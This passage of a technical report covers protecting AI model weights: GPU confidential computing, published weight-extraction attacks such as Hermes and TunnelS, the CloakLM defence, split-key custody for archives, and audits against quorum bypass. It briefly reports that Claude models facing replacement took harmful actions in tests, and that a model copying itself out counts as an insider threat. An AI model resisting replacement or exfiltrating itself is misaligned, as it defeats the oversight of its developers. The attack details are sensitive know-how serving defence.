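Each end of the connection counts the messages and uses the count in the encryption, so a thief who records a block and resends it only causes an error. A planned improvement would remove the bounce buffer by encrypting the PCIe connection in hardware, but it needs both a Blackwell GPU and a compatible CPU.

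The driver and firmware create the session key when the machine starts, and it disappears when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets. The custodians have no share of this key. The arrangement that protected the wrapping key has no effect from step 3 onwards.

### Is accelerator memory encrypted?

Published accounts disagree on whether weights sent over encrypted connections are also encrypted in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chrapek and colleagues write that the H100 doesn't encrypt its memory and that the Blackwell B100 does, though they couldn't test a B100 because no cloud provider offered one in confidential mode. In *CLOAKLM*, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) write that confidential mode on both generations controls who can read the memory but leaves its contents in plaintext.

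The white paper supports Jain and colleagues. It specifies 256-bit AES-GCM on every path into and out of the GPU, and says that incoming data is "decrypted and authenticated, and then processed". It never claims that the contents of HBM are encrypted, on either generation. One sentence mentions keys that "encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", but that sentence is about where the keys are kept, and the phrase could equally refer to data moving in and out.

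In its release notes, NVIDIA (2025) states that the RTX PRO 6000, another Blackwell GPU, encrypts traffic to its external memory. The entry for the B200 has no such statement. This difference makes sense because the RTX PRO 6000's memory chips sit on the circuit board around the GPU, where someone could attach probes to the wiring, while the B200's HBM sits in the same package as the GPU.

| | CPU to GPU | GPU to GPU | Memory |
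|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | encrypted | readable | plaintext, with access control |
| Blackwell B200 | encrypted | encrypted | access control, and no claim of encryption |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | encrypted | none, since each virtual machine gets one GPU | encrypted traffic to external memory |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | inside one protected domain | inside one protected domain | "protected", without saying how |

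The last row covers NVIDIA's newer rack-scale system. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes it as a single security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs that protects execution, memory and registers. That wording could mean either encryption or access control.

Until NVIDIA states otherwise, it is safest to assume that weights in a B200's memory are in plaintext. Encrypting them would make little difference against an attacker on the host while the GPU blocks the host from reading the protected part of its memory. But if a firmware bug or a deliberately caused fault disables that block, the attacker can read plaintext weights immediately, whereas encrypted weights would still require a key.

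Jain and colleagues argue that encrypting HBM would slow every memory access too much. The RTX PRO 6000 GPU can encrypt memory traffic, although its memory is slower than the B200's. Even with encrypted memory, the weights would be in plaintext inside the cores.

Less information is available about other manufacturers' chips. In 2025, Chrapek and colleagues knew of no accelerator enclave in large-scale use except NVIDIA's. Thiergart and colleagues mention one alternative, Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend chips. With Ascend-CC, the developer does not have to trust the CPU. The accelerator itself blocks the host from its memory, and its firmware checks that tasks arrive in an approved order. A developer who uses other accelerators should ask the manufacturer for a written answer on each column of the table.

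### What confidential mode costs

Operators will leave the protection off if it slows their jobs too much. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for a company called Confidential.ai, measured its effect on performance on one server with eight B200s and two Intel processors. They ran each job twice on the same GPUs, with the same disks and model files, and changed only whether the confidential modes of the GPU and CPU were on. They assumed the protection was secure and did not test their statement that weights stay encrypted in GPU memory.

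| Job | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | about 3% |
| One GPU, with patched serving software | under 1% in most tests |
| One GPU, with the serving software as shipped | 34–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The 34–39% loss is a software problem. Normally, the GPU starts computing the next token while the last one is still being copied to the CPU. In confidential mode, the unpatched software waited for the copy to finish, so the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%. Moving the copy to a separate thread removed nearly all of the loss.

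Confidential mode also adds about 12 microseconds to each encrypted command the processor sends to give the GPU work. One widely used serving program sent about 185 commands per step, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that would otherwise take 4.5. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. In a synthetic test, a step took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode when the processor sent every command separately, and 1.04 times as long when it sent them as one bundle.

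Encrypting NVLink lowered the bandwidth between GPUs by 10–18%, and software can't remove that overhead. Training slows more than answering questions does because its GPUs exchange data constantly. With a lower-precision number format, training took 24% longer. When answering questions, the GPUs exchange most of their data while reading the prompt, so the overhead is a larger share of the total time when the answer is short. The 229-billion-parameter model lost 14% of its performance with 256 tokens of output, but only about 1% with 2,048.

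A developer with 1,000 GPUs would need about 31 more to serve the same traffic at a 3% loss, and about 640 more at a 39% loss. A low loss is plausible, since NVIDIA reports minimal overhead in its own Blackwell test and Chrapek and colleagues measured 4–8% on a rented H100. But someone who turns the mode on without changing the software may see the higher loss and conclude that the protection is too expensive.

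### Seconds in transit, weeks in memory

Loading the weights is slower in confidential mode, because all of them have to cross the encrypted PCIe connection. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second for each GPU. Only one processor core at a time encrypts for each GPU, and adding threads didn't help, so the total speed grows only with the number of GPUs. If a one-terabyte model is spread evenly over eight GPUs that load at the same time, each receives 125 GB:

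125 GB ÷ 10 GB per second = 12.5 seconds

This is a minimum for this step alone. At 3.5 GB per second, another speed they measured, the transfer would take about 36 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds without encryption. Decrypting the file from storage takes longer, about three minutes at the speed Zhu and colleagues measured on one machine.

Suppose the server's next restart is four weeks later. That is 2.4 million seconds, about 190,000 times as long as the transfer. A thief who breaks in for one hour at a random time has roughly a 0.15% chance of being there during a load, when the data key is in memory, but the weights are on the accelerators during practically every hour.

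### Reading weights out of a GPU

Jain and colleagues describe two published attacks on GPUs outside confidential mode. In Hermes, a device attached to the PCIe connection records data sent to the GPU. The attacker can reconstruct the model from this recording without loss, and doesn't need to run software on the server. In TunnelS, an attacker with a modified NVIDIA driver reads the GPU's memory through unused PCIe capacity while the model keeps serving requests.

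In tests by Jain and colleagues, copying 48 GB this way took about 45 seconds. At that speed, an attacker reading eight GPUs in parallel would copy a terabyte in about two minutes, but would still have to get it past any limit on outbound traffic.

Confidential mode encrypts what the Hermes device records, and its access control should block the reads that TunnelS makes. Jain and colleagues write that most services run without confidential mode. They also argue, but didn't demonstrate, that someone who probes the hardware or gets past the GPU's firmware could read plaintext weights even with it on. Probing HBM would be harder than the 2025 attacks on CPU memory, because HBM has no removable modules to slide an interposer under.

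The white paper lists protection against "basic physical attacks" among NVIDIA's goals, including attacks that use interposers on PCIe or on the CPU's memory. It excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" but doesn't precisely distinguish the two. Protecting the CPU's memory depends on Intel's and AMD's encryption, which the 2025 interposer attacks got around, partly by forging attestation.

Rowhammer is a fault attack that flips bits in memory but doesn't by itself copy data. Flipping bits in the weights would damage the model, while flipping bits in the tables that set memory access permissions could expose the weights. This is another reason not to treat access control as equivalent to encryption.

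#### Scattering the weights

CloakLM, the defence that Jain and colleagues built, leaves the weights in plaintext but puts them in a confusing order. Ordinary serving software stores weights in large continuous blocks, in the order in which the model uses them. An attacker with the raw bytes can therefore tell where each layer begins. CloakLM changes this in three ways:

- It loads the layers in random order.
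- It scatters the weights over GPU memory in pages of 2 MB and can reshuffle the pages while the model runs.
- It fills unused PCIe capacity with dummy traffic to slow down anyone copying memory.

The model still runs correctly because the GPU has a map from the addresses that programs use to the real location of each page.

| | Ordinary serving | With CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters): share of addresses backed by continuous memory | 91% | 2.4% |
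| Largest part of a model rebuilt from a memory copy in about eight hours | 11 GB | less than about 64 MB |
| Time to copy 48 GB from a GPU | 45 seconds | over 8 minutes |
| Accuracy of a small yes-or-no classifier rebuilt from PCIe traffic | about 0.9 | about 0.5, the same as guessing |

For the memory test, Jain and colleagues assumed a fairly strong attacker who knew the model's architecture and had one correct input-output pair, and so could try different orders of the blocks until the output matched. The defenses added little overhead. A reshuffle took about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and reshuffling every 1,500 steps had no measurable effect on serving. The dummy traffic added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte.

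Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM only on L40S cards with 46 GB of memory and models of up to 30 billion parameters. They emulated the PCIe attack in software instead of using a physical recording device. CloakLM also assumes the host is fully trusted, so it does not protect against a thief who has taken over the server, the attacker a developer should most expect. Its stated aim is to make theft expensive rather than impossible.

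The memory test may also overstate the protection, because a thief might not have to try every page order. A 64 MB model occupies 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders, too many to try. But each page contains about a million two-byte weights in plaintext, and a thief might be able to recognise which pages belong together, perhaps by comparing them with an open model the developer started from. Jain and colleagues didn't test this, though they concede that determined attackers may find ways around the defence.

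The map is a weakness too. A terabyte of weights fills about half a million pages, and a list of their positions takes a little over a megabyte. A thief who steals the disordered weights needs only this small secret to put them in order, much as a thief of encrypted weights needs the key. But custodians can't hold shares of the map, because the GPU uses it constantly. GPUs usually keep such tables in their own memory, so a thief who copies all of that memory may also get the map. CloakLM's threat model excludes attackers who can read the map.

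Scattering is therefore a reasonable addition on rented GPUs without confidential mode, when the developer worries more about other tenants than about its own server. It doesn't replace confidential mode, and a developer can use both.

### What the SL5 draft requires of accelerators

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues accepts that data has to be in plaintext while a chip computes with it. Its control SR-9 therefore requires tamper protection everywhere an accelerator handles plaintext confidential data, including the compute cores and memory, not just in the component that stores the chip's keys. The response to tampering may include erasing the data, as some HSMs do with their keys. An HSM protects a few small secrets this way, whereas a B200 has about 180 GB of usable memory.

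Other controls in the draft concern an attacker who has taken over the host:

- The accelerator decides whether the host may read its memory, and the host can't override the decision even with full privileges.
- The accelerator shuts the host out before it decrypts incoming data, and encrypts its results before it lets the host back in.
- Accelerators identify each other without relying on the host, and encrypt all traffic between them.
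- Accelerators run only signed code, including the individual operations that make up a model.

Signed code can still leak the weights if the host chooses how to use it. For example, if the host is allowed to run an approved multiplication of the small matrix with the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and see the results, it gets (2, 3) and (7, 4), which are all four weights. Thiergart and colleagues call the general problem a composition attack, in which someone combines permitted operations to extract data.

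Two remedies seem promising. The accelerator's firmware can check that operations run in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, or the developer can fuse the operations into larger programs and verify that these can't leak data, alone or in combination. The second option doesn't need the manufacturer's help but may be more work for the developer.

Today's chips don't meet these requirements. According to the draft, Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks depend on the CPU's enclave as well as the accelerator, and commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Hardware features take years to develop, so Thiergart and colleagues urge developers to approach manufacturers while a chip is still being designed. They aim to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, but list whether suitable accelerators will be available by then as an open question.

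Until such chips exist, the building has to provide the physical protection. The draft also requires that two authorised people be present in server areas and that systems processing the weights be housed in shielded racks.

### What custodians can still do

Once the weights are on the accelerators, splitting the key no longer protects them from a thief on that server, however many custodians hold shares. Protection then depends on confidential mode, strict control of the code that runs, guarded racks, and limits on how much data can leave. A developer who can afford only one improvement should usually choose one of these over adding custodians, because the weights are exposed for much longer than the key.

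Custodians control whether the weights can be decrypted for the next load, so the developer can make the weights harder to steal by unloading a model when nobody needs it. If staff use an internal model eight hours a day, unloading it for the other sixteen cuts its time in plaintext by two-thirds. A thief who breaks in at night then finds only ciphertext and has to stay until the model is loaded in the morning, which gives the developer more time to notice the intrusion.

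Unloading the weights daily requires an extra load each day, which gives a thief another chance to capture a key. Daily unloading therefore suits threshold decryption much better than a combiner that rebuilds the wrapping key each time. The developer should also confirm that unloading clears the GPU's memory. Jain and colleagues mention, but don't defend against, attacks that recover data that earlier programs left behind. A thief who recovered leftover weights this way wouldn't need a key.

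## Split keys for offline backups and archived weights

An archived model isn't loaded on any accelerator. Its encrypted weights stay on disks or tapes for years, no server needs the data key, and the custodians may rebuild that key once in a decade or never. There is usually no running machine from which a thief could read the weights, and no combiner where the thief could wait for the next reassembly. The thief has to get the ciphertext and steal key shares from k custodians, which is the attack that key splitting makes hard.

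In the earlier example of a running service, a three-of-five split cut the yearly risk only from about 3% to about 1%, because the 1% risk at the combiner remained. For an archive, suppose that each share of the key has a 2% chance of theft over ten years, and that the custodians rebuild the key once, with a 0.01% chance that a thief captures it. If one person held the whole key, the ten-year risk would be 2.01%. A three-of-five split cuts that risk roughly a hundredfold, to about 0.018%, compared with threefold for the service.

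### Why developers keep old weights

Some copies of the weights are kept only as backups, because a failed disk, a mistaken command or an intruder who erases storage could destroy a model that was expensive to train. RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

Developers also keep models they no longer offer. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It wants to be able to offer old models again and to let researchers compare them with newer ones. It also mentions users who value a particular model and, as the most speculative reason, the possibility that a model's own preferences matter morally. In some tests, Claude models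 facing replacement had taken harmful actions to avoid it, and Anthropic hopes gentler retirements will make this less likely.

Storing a model is cheap compared with running it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 available as an exception after retiring it in January 2026, but made no similar promise for later models because operating costs rise roughly in line with the number of models on offer. Most retired models will therefore exist only as files.

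Anthropic's promise to preserve its model weights ends if the company closes. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, argues that Anthropic could also arrange for others to take over the weights in that case. Splitting the key can help only partly. If any three of five shares open the archive, outside institutions that hold two can't open it once the company's own custodians have dispersed. If they hold three, they can open it at any time, and only a contract stops them from doing so while the company is still in business.

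Every archive is also another copy to guard. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups may defeat the confidentiality of weights that an enclave otherwise protects. RAND makes the same point about any extra copy with weaker security. For SL3, the middle of its five levels, RAND recommends keeping weights in a few centrally managed places, letting no more than 20 people copy them, and requiring several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy. A nightly backup job on a loading server could make a full copy without anyone's approval.

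### Choosing k and n for ten years

If the custodians of an archive's split key lose too many shares, nobody can ever decrypt the weights again, but a thief who gets k shares, the number needed to rebuild the key, can decrypt them. For a fixed total number of shares, raising k makes theft harder and permanent loss more likely.

Suppose that over ten years each share has a 5% chance of loss and a 2% chance of theft, all independent. These rates are assumptions, and the theft rate is about a tenth of the one used earlier for custodians in daily service, since these shares stay in safes. A 3-of-3 split fails if even one share is lost:

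1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%

A 3-of-5 split fails only if at least three shares are lost:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.12%

| Who holds the key | Archive becomes unreadable | Thief gets enough shares |
|---|---|---|
| one person, whole key | 5% | 2% |
| 3-of-3 | 14.3% | 0.0008% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 0.12% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.008% |
| 4-of-7 | 0.02% | 0.0005% |

With a 3-of-3 split, the archive is almost three times as likely to be lost as when a single careful person holds the whole key. Going from 3-of-3 to 2-of-3 lowers the risk of loss by about 13.5 percentage points and raises the risk of theft by about 0.12 points. A 3-of-3 split is therefore the better choice only if the developer thinks theft would be more than about 115 times as bad as losing the model. Some developers may think so about a model that could help someone build a weapon.

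A 3-of-5 split protects better than 2-of-3 against both theft and loss of the key, and 4-of-7 protects better than 3-of-5. As long as the custodians are independent, the only drawback of adding more while keeping the threshold k at a bare majority is the extra effort.

These figures assume that a thief copies a share and leaves the original in place. If the thief takes the card or sheet of paper itself, the custodian loses the share too, and the chance that the archive becomes unreadable under 3-of-5 rises from 0.12% to about 0.30%.

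RAND is stricter for SL5. Its "irrecoverable key policy" allows no alternative way to get a key back, so losing the key means losing the data forever. This is hard to reconcile with a promise to preserve a model. A 3-of-5 split may be a workable compromise, because it tolerates two lost shares without adding a second way to obtain the key. On a strict reading of the policy, though, the spare shares are themselves a recovery system.

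### The election nobody could count

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the academic society behind the main cryptography conferences, could not read the result of its own board election. According to IACR, members were to vote through Helios, an online system with a verifiable count.

Three trustees each held part of the key material. Decryption needed a partial result from all three, making it 3-of-3 threshold decryption. One trustee lost his private key. In its announcement, IACR called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said that obtaining the outcome was technically impossible. Gutmann (2025) forwarded the announcement to a cryptography mailing list in *When your security is too secure*.

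The rule was deliberately strict so that no two trustees could work out the result or read individual votes by themselves. heise online's *WTF* comments that a group of cryptographers seems to have considered collusion a much greater risk than locking itself out.

Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, reported that IACR decided to hold the election again with a 2-of-3 split. NDTV reported that the trustee, Moti Yung, resigned and that Michel Abdalla, IACR's president at the time according to its election page, replaced him. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, the association also planned clearer written procedures for the trustees.

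The new rule lets two trustees collude, which the old rule was meant to prevent. A reader pointed this out in a comment on Schneier's post, and another proposed 3-of-5, which would have kept the old protection and tolerated two lost keys. On the figures above, 3-of-5 is the better design, though it requires finding two more trustees.

One election is weak evidence of how often people lose keys, but it does show that experts can lose them within weeks, long before an archive's ten years are up. IACR's members could vote again, whereas a developer who lost an archive would have to retrain the model and would end up with a different one.

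### Shared buildings, employers and devices

These calculations assume that shares are lost or stolen independently, which isn't true of shares kept in the same building. Suppose that over ten years, each building that holds shares has a 1% chance of a fire or flood that destroys everything in it and a 0.5% chance of a burglary in which thieves copy every share there. These risks are in addition to the 5% and 2% for each share.

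| Where five shares of a 3-of-5 split are | Archive becomes unreadable | Thief gets three shares |
|---|---|---|
| five buildings | 0.19% | 0.015% |
| three buildings, with two, two and one | 0.44% | 0.07% |
| three buildings, with three, one and one | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| one building | 1.1% | 0.5% |

The last two rows are nearly the same because once three shares are in one building, a single fire can make the key unrecoverable and a single burglary can expose it, even if the other two shares are elsewhere. A building should hold at most k − 1 shares, so that a burglar can't get a quorum, and at most n − k, so that a quorum survives a fire. For 3-of-5, both limits are two.

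Custodians with the same employer can all lose their jobs in one round of layoffs, or receive the same order from a manager or a court. Custodians also leave through ordinary turnover. If a tenth of the staff leave each year, independently, the chance that at least three of the original five custodians remain after ten years is only about 23%. Shares therefore have to be assigned to positions, with a recorded handover whenever someone leaves. A departing custodian may have kept a copy, so the developer should issue new shares after each departure.

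If all five shares are on the same model of memory stick, one defect or one discontinued reader can also make them all unreadable. Each custodian could keep a second copy on paper, since a share of a 32-byte key is only about 64 characters. If the two copies are equally likely to be lost or stolen and independent of each other, the chance of losing the archive becomes negligible, but the chance that a thief gets three shares rises from 0.008% to about 0.06%. For a model that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, it is probably better to use two kinds of device across the five custodians than to give each custodian a second copy.

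#### Finding and replacing a lost share

Losing a share is much less of a threat if somebody notices. At setup, the developer can record a hash of each share. A share is a long random number, so nobody can work it out from its hash. Once a year, each custodian computes the hash on an offline device and compares it with the record, without bringing any shares together.

If the developer replaces lost shares every year, the archive becomes unreadable only if three custodians lose theirs within the same year. This lowers the chance of losing the archive over ten years from 0.12% to about 0.0013%.

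The custodians can replace a share without rebuilding the key. In the example with the secret 42, suppose custodian 5 has lost the share 26, and custodians 1, 2 and 4 have 65, 7 and 36. The same interpolation that gives the polynomial's value at zero can give its value at five, with weights 1, −2 and 2:

65 − 2 × 7 + 2 × 36 = 123, which leaves 26 modulo 97

If the three helping custodians sent their terms directly to custodian 5, custodian 5 could work out all their shares. To prevent this, each helper splits its term into three random pieces that add up to the term modulo 97, keeps one piece, and sends one to each of the other two helpers.

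| | Piece for custodian 1 | Piece for custodian 2 | Piece for custodian 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custodian 1's term, 65 | 20 | 30 | 15 |
| Custodian 2's term, 83 | 50 | 10 | 23 |
| Custodian 4's term, 72 | 40 | 60 | 69 |
| Sum modulo 97 | 13 | 3 | 10 |

Custodian 5 receives only 13, 3 and 10, which add up to 26.

### Azure's recovery quorum

Azure Managed HSM, a Microsoft cloud service that gives each customer a dedicated HSM, requires a quorum of private keys for recovery. Microsoft's *Security domain in Managed HSM overview* describes the security domain, an encrypted file containing the HSM's backup, user credentials and the data encryption key unique to that HSM. To get the file, the customer creates at least three RSA key pairs, sends Microsoft the public keys and chooses how many of the private keys recovery will require, up to ten. The service protects the file using Shamir's scheme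 and those public keys. The HSM becomes usable only after the customer has downloaded the file, so no one can put off the backup.

The custodians keep the private keys but have no part in daily decryption, which the HSM does alone under its access rules. They are needed if every HSM behind the service is destroyed, or if the customer deleted the HSM and wants to restore it.

Microsoft can't recover the file or the keys in it. It tells customers to store each private key on its own offline device, with the devices in safes in different regions, and to record every change of possession. It recommends a review at least every quarter and whenever a custodian leaves or loses a device.

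Microsoft's advice on quorum size is less consistent. It recommends at least three, but its example requires only two of four custodians, and its *Quickstart* sets up a 2-of-3 quorum. At the assumed rates, the chance of losing the archive with a 2-of-4 quorum is 0.05%. The chance of a thief getting enough keys is 0.23%, which is 30 times the chance with 3-of-5, so a developer should follow the recommendation rather than the examples.

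To recover, the developer needs the file, the quorum's private keys and a backup of the HSM's contents. Microsoft notes in its recovery guide that the new HSM receives what the old one held when the backup was taken. A wrapping key created after the last backup is therefore lost, and every archive that depends on it can no longer be decrypted. The restore also brings back the old role assignments, which may include people whose access the developer has since removed.

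Microsoft treats a lost security domain as compromised. The customer must then decrypt all the data with the existing HSM and set up a new one, because keys can't move between HSMs with different security domains. For archived weights, that means fetching every disk from storage and encrypting it again. This works only while the old HSM still runs, so a developer who discovers the loss after the HSM has failed can't recover the archive.

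RSA is a weakness when a file has to stay secret for a decade, because a large quantum computer could decrypt a security domain that someone stole years earlier. Plain Shamir shares don't have this problem, and a quantum computer doesn't seriously threaten 256-bit AES. A developer who can keep shares on cards or paper doesn't need public-key encryption in an archive.

### Making an archive and restoring it

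A procedure for one model could look like this.

1. On an offline machine, staff encrypt the weights under a new data key that the developer uses for nothing else. The key of the running model won't do, because it has been on every loading server.
2. They record a hash of each encrypted piece of the file and one of the original weights.
3. The machine splits the data key three-of-five, writes one share to each custodian's device and records the hash of each share.
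4. Before erasing the key, staff rebuild it from shares 1, 2 and 3 and from shares 3, 4 and 5, decrypt the stored copy with it and compare the result with the original hash.
5. They erase the key, and destroy any unencrypted copy that nobody needs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the same advice about weights that remain after training, since a leftover plaintext copy is easier to steal.
6. The ciphertext goes to at least two sites, and no share is kept at either.

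A developer with dozens of archives can give each its own data key and wrap all of one year's data keys under one wrapping key, which the custodians hold in shares. Each custodian then has one new share a year to look after. However, anyone who captures a wrapping key can decrypt all of that year's models, though not those of other years.

AES-GCM can encrypt at most about 64 GiB in a single operation, so two terabytes need at least 30 separately encrypted pieces. Smaller pieces make repairs easier. If the file is split into 2,000 one-gigabyte pieces and each has a 0.1% chance of damage over ten years, the chance that at least one piece in a single copy is damaged is about 86%. With two independent copies, the chance that the same piece is damaged in both is about 0.2%. Staff can check the hashes every year without the key, find the damaged pieces and replace them from the other site.

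#### What else has to survive

RAND points out that running a model requires its architecture, the arrangement of calculations that uses the weights, as well as the weights themselves. The archive should also include the code that loads and runs the model, the tables that turn text into the model's input, and a description of the file format. Anthropic also keeps a report with each retired model, including a recorded interview with the model about its development and use.

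The shares need instructions as well. If someone combines three correct shares from the example, 65, 7 and 36, but calculates modulo 101 instead of 97, they get 3 instead of 42, with no error or warning. Each custodian should have a printed sheet with the custodian's number, the modulus, and the name and version of the program that combines the shares. None of this is secret. The program's source code should be stored unencrypted with the archive, since staff need it before they can decrypt anything.

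#### Rehearsals

A yearly rehearsal can use a small dummy archive, made with the same software as the real one and encrypted under a test key whose shares are stored on the same kinds of devices. The custodians travel, find their PINs, combine the test shares and restore the dummy file. This shows whether the custodians can still follow the procedure and whether the readers and programs still work. It doesn't show whether the real shares and ciphertext are intact, so the yearly hash checks are still needed.

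Such a test might have helped the IACR's trustees. A trial decryption just before voting opened would have shown if a key had already been lost, but it would not have caught a loss during the weeks of voting.

A rehearsal with the real key is the only complete test, but it exposes a key that otherwise stays split while the weights are in storage. This makes sense every few years, or when the developer is changing storage hardware anyway. The machine that combines the shares should be offline and follow the same rules against stray copies as any other combiner. A witnessed script like those used in the DNS root ceremonies suits the session. The data key should be erased from memory as soon as decryption finishes, because reading two terabytes from a disk at 200 megabytes per second already takes close to three hours.

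After any real reassembly, staff should encrypt the weights again under a new key, issue new shares, and destroy the old shares and the old ciphertext. The machine that reassembled the key may have leaked it without anyone noticing. A developer who rebuilds the key to put the model back into service should do the same for the copy that stays in storage, because the old data key has been on a loading server.

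### What new shares and new keys can't undo

As with threshold decryption, custodians can refresh their shares without changing the key. In the running example, adding 10x + 20x² changes the shares of custodians 1, 2 and 4 from 65, 7 and 36 to 95, 10 and 8. A thief who combines the old shares 65 and 7 with the new share 8 gets 65 instead of the key, 42. If the shares are refreshed every year, the thief has to rob three custodians within one year, and the chance that the key is stolen over ten years falls from 0.008% to about 0.00008%.

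Any three old shares can still rebuild the key until the custodians destroy them, preferably in front of a witness. If each custodian keeps the old card in the same safe as the new one, a thief who robs three custodians in three different years can still rebuild the key from the old shares, which the refresh was meant to prevent.

Changing the data key has a different limit, which depends on what the thief already has.

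| What the thief already has | What a new key does | What destroying all the old shares does |
|---|---|---|
| the old ciphertext, but fewer than three shares | nothing for the stolen copy | makes the stolen copy permanently unreadable |
| the old key, but no ciphertext | makes the key useless, once no old ciphertext is left to steal | nothing |
| both | nothing | nothing |

The case in the top row is the most likely for an archive, since disks are moved around and copies of the ciphertext accumulate over the years. Re-encrypting the remaining copies doesn't protect a missing disk, because that disk is still encrypted under the old key. Its protection depends on destroying the old shares.

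Developers can use the same method to delete a model on purpose. Overwriting every copy of a two-terabyte file on several sites is slow and hard to verify, whereas destroying a few short shares is quick. For a three-of-five split, custodians must destroy at least three shares so that no quorum survives. But if a thief has copied share 1 and custodians 1, 2 and 3 destroy theirs, the thief's copy still makes a quorum with shares 4 and 5, so custodians should destroy all five.

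Even then, the archive is unrecoverable only if no old generation of shares still has three left and nobody has the data key or an unencrypted copy of the weights. No one can prove that a copy doesn't exist. The best evidence comes from keeping shares in devices that never release them and recording each device's history from first use to destruction.

Any three of the five custodians can also make the model unreadable by destroying their shares, without anyone else's permission and even if the company had promised to preserve it. A larger n helps, since four of seven custodians would have to agree. A yearly hash check also helps, because the remaining custodians can replace the first missing shares while they still have a quorum.

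## Checking that no one can get round the quorum

Under a correct 3-of-5 split, no two people can rebuild the key from their shares. An auditor also has to establish the smallest number of people who could get the weights by any route, including routes that don't use the shares. RAND treats different kinds of attack as independent paths to the weights, and warns that extra investment against one doesn't make up for a gap in another. If one administrator can copy an unencrypted file of the weights, adding more custodians doesn't close that route.

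### Copies that no longer need the custodians

A training program saves the model regularly so that a hardware failure doesn't destroy weeks of work. Each saved copy, called a checkpoint, contains all the weights. The training cluster may write checkpoints unencrypted to storage that the whole research team can read, and if the developer sets up the custodians only when the model is finished, the old checkpoints stay there. Researchers also make their own copies, such as a smaller version for a test.

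Searching by file name misses renamed copies, so the auditor should list every large file and try to compress a sample of each. Ciphertext doesn't shrink, but ordinary 16-bit weights usually do, because the bits that set each number's scale take few distinct values. A heavily compressed copy of a model may not shrink either, so the auditor should check that every file that doesn't shrink is on the developer's list of encrypted files. From SL2 upward, RAND wants developers either to prevent unencrypted copies or to search for them regularly. The lasting fix is to encrypt each checkpoint as the program saves it, and to delete the old unencrypted checkpoints along with any earlier versions that the storage system keeps.

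Research tools, like a stray file, can let someone get round the quorum. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and for studying a model's inner workings gives its user full access to the weights. Even a function that returns the single weight at a given position is enough, because a researcher can call it repeatedly to collect them all. RAND suggests offering only functions that the security team has reviewed, or capping the total output. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues bans interactive coding next to the weights.

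A cached data key is harder to spot. An engineer who doesn't want to wake the custodians for every restart may keep a copy of the key in a password store, and anyone who can read that store can then decrypt the weights alone. To check for this, the auditor takes three of the five custodians offline and restarts a server, which must then fail to load the model. This test catches a copy on any machine that the servers use, while the search for a dummy key covers only the combiner. The auditor can also compare the servers' logs with the custodians' logs. If the servers loaded the model 430 times in a month and the custodians released a key 12 times, either each release served about 36 loads, which the developer should be able to show, or some program kept the key. After deleting any copy, the developer still has to re-encrypt the weights under a new data key.

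### Several shares under one person's control

The restart test also exposes a service that holds enough shares to rebuild the key alone. This can happen gradually, as custodians tire of night calls and give the service their shares one after another, each thinking that a single share is harmless. In the logs, three shares then arrive from the same address within a second, which is unlikely if three people are entering them. The developer should issue new shares, destroy the old ones and leave the service with two at most.

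Many companies use one system to install software on every laptop and one team to reset logins. If three custodians keep their shares on such laptops, an administrator can install a program that records each share when its custodian uses it. The auditor should ask who can install software on each custodian's device and who can reset each custodian's login, then look for any name that comes up for three custodians.

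At SL3, RAND recommends that every device on the organisation's network run the required security and monitoring software. This gives one team control of all the custodians' laptops, and a way round the quorum if the shares are kept there. The shares should therefore be on smartcards, or on devices that do nothing else and never join that network. The auditor's list should also include any outside login provider. RAND cites the 2022 breach of Okta, a login provider, which gave one group of attackers access to 366 companies.

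An AI agent that can use several employees' accounts counts as one person toward the quorum, because whoever controls the agent controls all of those accounts. Thiergart and colleagues class a model that tries to copy itself out as a form of insider threat, though their draft doesn't yet include measures specific to that threat.

### One source for every custodian

The custodians' reference values can also come from one person. If the same engineer changes the enclave's code, builds it and supplies the new measurement, all five custodians are relying on that engineer. For each of the past year's releases, the auditor should record who approved the code, who ran the build and who supplied the reference value. If one person did all three for any release, that person could have got round the quorum.

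Emergency releases need the closest checking. RAND's SL3 requires at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code, and nobody may be able to bypass this rule, whether with a "force submit" button or by editing the files directly. SL4 adds a wait of at least 24 hours between proposal and approval, so that an attacker who has taken over several employees' devices can't get a change approved overnight.

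For models that run on someone else's hardware, NVIDIA separates two roles. The model's owner defines the approved workload, and a key-release authority keeps the reference values and audits releases. A developer that runs its own models may fill both roles, but it should assign them to different people and have each custodian's owner rebuild the enclave program independently.

The custodians may also have separate administrators but run the same supplier's software. One engineer at that supplier could send all five an update that leaks their shares, especially if updates install automatically. An inventory of the custodians' software reveals the shared supplier. The supplier could also send such an update unknowingly. RAND mentions a backdoor discovered in 2024 in a common Linux program, which an open-source maintainer had included without knowing it.

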